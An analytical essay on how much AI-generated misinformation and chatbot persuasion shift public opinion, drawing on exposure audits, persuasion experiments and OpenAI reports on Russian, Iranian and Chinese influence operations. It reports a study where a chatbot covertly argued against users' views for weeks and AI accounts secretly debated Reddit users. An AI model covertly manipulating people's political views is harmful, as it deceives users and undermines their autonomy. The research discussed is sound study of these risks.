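Sceptics such as Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reply in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people could already find far more misinformation than they consumed, so adding to the supply makes little difference unless more people want it. They also doubt that more realistic fakes would be much more effective, partly because rough-looking material can seem more authentic. As for tailoring, AI doesn't improve the advertising systems that decide who sees which message. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, targeted messages have little effect because most recipients don't pay attention to them.

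In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Nature, 2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed behavioural research and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small minority who are strongly motivated to look for it. David Rothschild, one of the researchers, told Undark in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that people who come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites are "very, very rare". Other researchers disagree. Scientific American cites a commentary, also in Nature, arguing that online misinformation is an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

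Both sceptical papers came out before most of the growth in AI-generated video. The argument about demand works well for websites that people have to seek out, but it is weaker for recommendation feeds, where someone who opened TikTok for recipes can be shown a false claim about vaccines. However, a feed can only show a person a limited number of videos a day. If an AI-generated falsehood takes the place of a human-made one, the person sees no more falsehoods than before.

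*Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) found that generative AI did not have the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections, and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. AI has improved a lot since then, so 2024 is a weak guide to later elections. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) now accepts that AI can out-argue people, but he thinks persuasiveness is "the 'easy' part" and that getting someone's attention is much harder.

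### Reach, effect and persistence

The two sides' claims are easier to compare as parts of one calculation:

$$\text{average change in opinion} = \text{reach} \times \text{effect per person reached} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

A campaign's effect on public opinion is the product of three quantities: the share of the population it reaches, how far the content shifts the opinions of the people who see it, and how much of that shift remains when it matters, such as on election day. If any one of these is close to zero, the campaign has almost no effect.

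The table shows the calculation with two sets of made-up numbers. Opinion runs from 0 (strongly against a policy) to 100 (strongly in favour).

| | Reach | Effect per person reached | Share that lasts | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's assumptions | 10% | 1 point | 40% | 0.04 points |
| Worried person's assumptions | 60% | 5 points | 80% | 2.4 points |

None of these numbers is absurd, yet the second result is 60 times the first. Even 2.4 points is an average movement on a scale, not 2.4% of voters changing sides. Many people could become slightly less sure of their view and still vote as before.

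Sceptics most firmly reject the argument that a greater volume of content will reach more people, since people have no more hours in the day than before. Tailoring content to its audience should increase the effect per person. Repetition could increase both the effect and how long it lasts, because an account that posts every day can renew an impression before it fades. Fake accounts could increase reach, effect per person and duration if they make a post look popular enough for a platform to recommend it. However, rival campaigns can use the same tools, and their effects would partly cancel out.

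*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that a person has to receive a message and then accept it. According to Simon, the paper estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 with traditional campaigning. AI makes writing the message almost free, but the total cost falls by only about a quarter to a half because the campaign still has to pay to reach people. This supports the sceptics' view that reach is the main constraint, at least for campaigns that pay for it, though distribution is free for the maker of a video that a platform recommends.

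### How often people see misleading AI-generated posts

The best figures on exposure come from Science Feedback, a non-profit that checks scientific claims. For *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, it and its partners sampled posts from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025, and professional fact-checkers judged whether each post was misleading. Posts with more views were more likely to be sampled, so the results approximate what people saw on the topics covered.

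On TikTok, 25% of the sampled posts were misleading, and 24% of those contained AI-generated images or video. About 6% of all sampled posts were therefore misleading and contained AI-generated visuals.

| Platform | Misleading posts | Share of those with AI-generated content | Misleading posts with AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| YouTube | 12% | 19% | 2.3% |
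| Facebook | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| X | 11% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | none found | none found |

Even on TikTok, fact-checkers could identify no AI-generated images or video in about three-quarters of the misleading posts, so removing everything AI-generated would have left most of those posts up.

The samples cover only posts about public-interest topics, such as health and the war in Ukraine, so these percentages don't apply to whole feeds. If a fifth of the videos a TikTok user watches are about such topics, misleading posts with AI-generated content would make up 1.2% of what they watch, or about one a day for someone who watches 100 videos a day. If a twentieth of the videos are about such topics, the same person would see about two misleading posts a week.

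Much of the misleading AI-generated content has little to do with politics. Health made up 57% of these posts on TikTok and 61% on YouTube, and a growing number impersonated real doctors or used invented ones. Misleading AI-generated posts on all other topics, including the war and national politics, made up about 2.6% of the sampled posts on TikTok and 0.9% on YouTube. These smaller figures are more relevant to elections, though the larger ones are still a serious matter for anyone worried about false cures.

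Science Feedback's figure of 25% and Budak and colleagues' claim that most people see little false content can both be true. Someone who mostly watches football videos could see few misleading posts overall, even if a quarter of the health and war videos they see are misleading. The misleading AI-generated posts had about 34 million views in total, 69% of them on TikTok, but the samples don't show how concentrated these views were among users.

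Per post and per thousand followers, accounts that often post misinformation also got about 11 times as many interactions as credible accounts on YouTube, ten times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. Recommendation feeds may favour these accounts, or their followers may be more enthusiastic. The finding weakens the idea that misleading content only reaches people who go looking for it, but interactions aren't views, and a credible account with many more followers could still have the larger audience.

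These figures are over a year old, and they measure only false or misleading content. AI-generated propaganda can also consist of facts and sincere opinions, which a fact-checker would not flag.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

The strongest evidence for concern comes from experiments in which people argue with a chatbot. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), UK participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

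| Who did the persuading | Average change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, so it can influence what people do as well as what they say in a survey.

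In an earlier experiment of the same kind, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. If the same applied here, about five of the 13 points would remain.

Voters' preferences between candidates are harder to change than their views on policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment in which likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. That was still about four times the effect of a typical political advertisement.

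Tailoring messages to the recipient made them little more persuasive in these tests. Simon reports that in a study of more than 42,000 people, chatbots that gave more facts were more persuasive, while adapting answers to a person's attitudes and background made little difference. Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found no evidence that targeted messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. A campaign that used AI to write a million personalised posts might therefore be little more persuasive than one that wrote a single good post.

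People may also learn to resist AI political persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success in preparing them to do so.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most of this research relies on "enforced exposure". Researchers recruit people, pay them and have them talk to the AI, so every participant is exposed to it. In ordinary life, few people seem willing to do this. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in Science, notes that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

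American campaigns got a similar response before the midterm elections of November 2026, when some of them used chatbots to text voters. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose that each of them moved by the full 13 points and that 40% of the change lasted. Average opinion among the targeted voters would shift by

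$$0.017 \times 13 \times 0.4 \approx 0.09 \text{ points}$$

This is probably too high, because many of those who replied won't have had a full conversation.

Chatbots could get around the problem by slipping arguments into conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

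Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the three groups were the same size, the margin of error would be about 0.09 standard deviations either way, or less if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier views. The covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times larger than the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to that of the open conversation.

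The covert result already partly accounts for reach, because the chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and some participants may have seen few or no arguments. This makes the experiment more realistic than most, but covert persuasion could work better on a subject people discuss with chatbots every day. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have a political argument.

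### Why a passing video differs from a conversation

Unlike a chatbot, a video in a feed can reach people without their agreeing to a conversation, but it has far less time to change their minds. The conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' main experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes and six exchanges. At an average of 294 words per reply, the AI would have written about 1,800 words. A 30-second video narrated at a normal speaking pace has room for about 75.

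The number of words seems to matter a lot. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so short messages can persuade when someone reads them and answers. A chatbot can also respond to a person's particular objection, which a recorded video can't do.

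AI-written messages also persuade people without any interaction. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same AI. The differences were 2.9 and 3.6 points, so the message alone must have moved people by about seven points. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an effect of almost ten points for written messages about policies. Argyle and colleagues found that interaction added little.

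So a short message can change people's views, at least briefly, if they read it carefully. The bigger difference between these experiments and a social media feed is probably attention, since someone scrolling through TikTok may skip a political video within a second.

There is little direct evidence on video, and most of it concerns human-made videos. In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a human-made campaign video. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer chatbots on 19,145 people for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They found that the chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, including videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

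No recent experiment seems to have compared how AI-generated and human-made political videos affect voters' opinions. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with a deepfake of an official confessing to bribery comes closest, but the official was fictional, so viewers had no earlier opinion to change. People who see a fake video of a president already have opinions shaped by years of news coverage and party loyalty. Until someone runs the comparison, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that a political video shifts the opinions of people who watch it by about one point, as a typical advertisement does.

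### Influence campaigns and the attention they drew

Campaigns that try to manipulate opinion with AI do exist. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI, which bans ChatGPT accounts involved in covert operations and publishes reports on the operations. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, but also to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. It ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which hired locals who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings,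 and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

*OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2. But the operation's success doesn't seem to have come from mass-produced content. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and the centre's employees did much of the published research themselves. OpenAI said the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

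The Iranian operation used seven fake journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but there is no count of how many people read the articles. The operators also used ChatGPT to produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles had a better chance of being read because they appeared in real publications that already had audiences.

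Other recent operations drew less attention. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian-linked campaign that used a fake think tank, copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign appeared to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a network from China that posted comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* describes the result as "basically nothing". Many Americans were already arguing about data centres, so even if the comments had been popular, their effect would be hard to isolate.

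In a 2024 NPR story carried by Michigan Public, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said AI helps operators write more and translate better, but doesn't solve their main problem, which is reaching people in a credible way. He also warned against complacency.

Commercial slop has done better at finding an audience. The YouTube network that DFRLab found imitating war news had nearly two billion views, and its makers seem to have wanted advertising money. If AI-generated video changes political opinions, channels like these could be responsible even though nobody planned it. But they have no single message, so any effects might partly cancel out. No one appears to have measured these effects.

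Domestic campaigns have also used AI openly. Tadepalli reports that American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost heavily, while polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that the advertisements didn't work. The evidence is weak, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, but it makes a very large effect in the Republicans' favour less likely.

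### What these measurements could miss

A campaign can matter without moving average opinion much. If one voter in 1,000 switches from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by 0.2 percentage points, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. In an election with five million voters, that is 10,000 votes, which would decide the result only if it were very close, as some elections are.

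Nobody could reliably detect a change that small. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, and even a perfect experiment would need about four million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A lack of evidence for mass manipulation is therefore strong evidence against large effects but very weak evidence against tiny ones. Being unable to rule out a tiny effect doesn't justify blaming AI for a narrow defeat.

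In a crisis, a fake video of an explosion or a run on a bank could do its damage within an hour, before anyone has checked it, and a survey a month later might find no trace of the effect. The sceptics' argument about scarce attention is also weaker at such times, because many people are urgently looking for news and there may be little reliable information. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfakes among the results for searches such as "war" and "flood", so some of these people probably come across them. Fakes could also do harm by making people doubt real footage, and that doubt wouldn't show up as support for any side.

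Budak and colleagues argue that exposure to false content is concentrated in a minority, and they recommend focusing on these heavily exposed users. If they are right about the concentration, a few people could see enough false content to become violent or refuse medical treatment while everyone else's views stay the same.

Some campaigns have probably escaped notice. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for use with other companies' models. Operators can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company monitors their use. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement discredit Japan's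 prime minister, but the user could have asked another model.

Even campaigns that people notice can go unattributed. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Latin American case involved activity that nobody had previously linked to Russia. Individual AI accounts can also be hard to spot. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a discontinued experiment in which researchers had AI accounts debate people on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without telling them. *Misinformed about misinformation* points out that platforms now share less data with researchers, so outsiders have fewer ways to check.

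The known campaigns may therefore be unusually clumsy. But a campaign that changed millions of minds would need an enormous audience, which is difficult to hide. It should also produce a shift in opinion polls that other events don't explain. Undetected campaigns with small or local effects are much more plausible than one that has changed a whole country's opinion.
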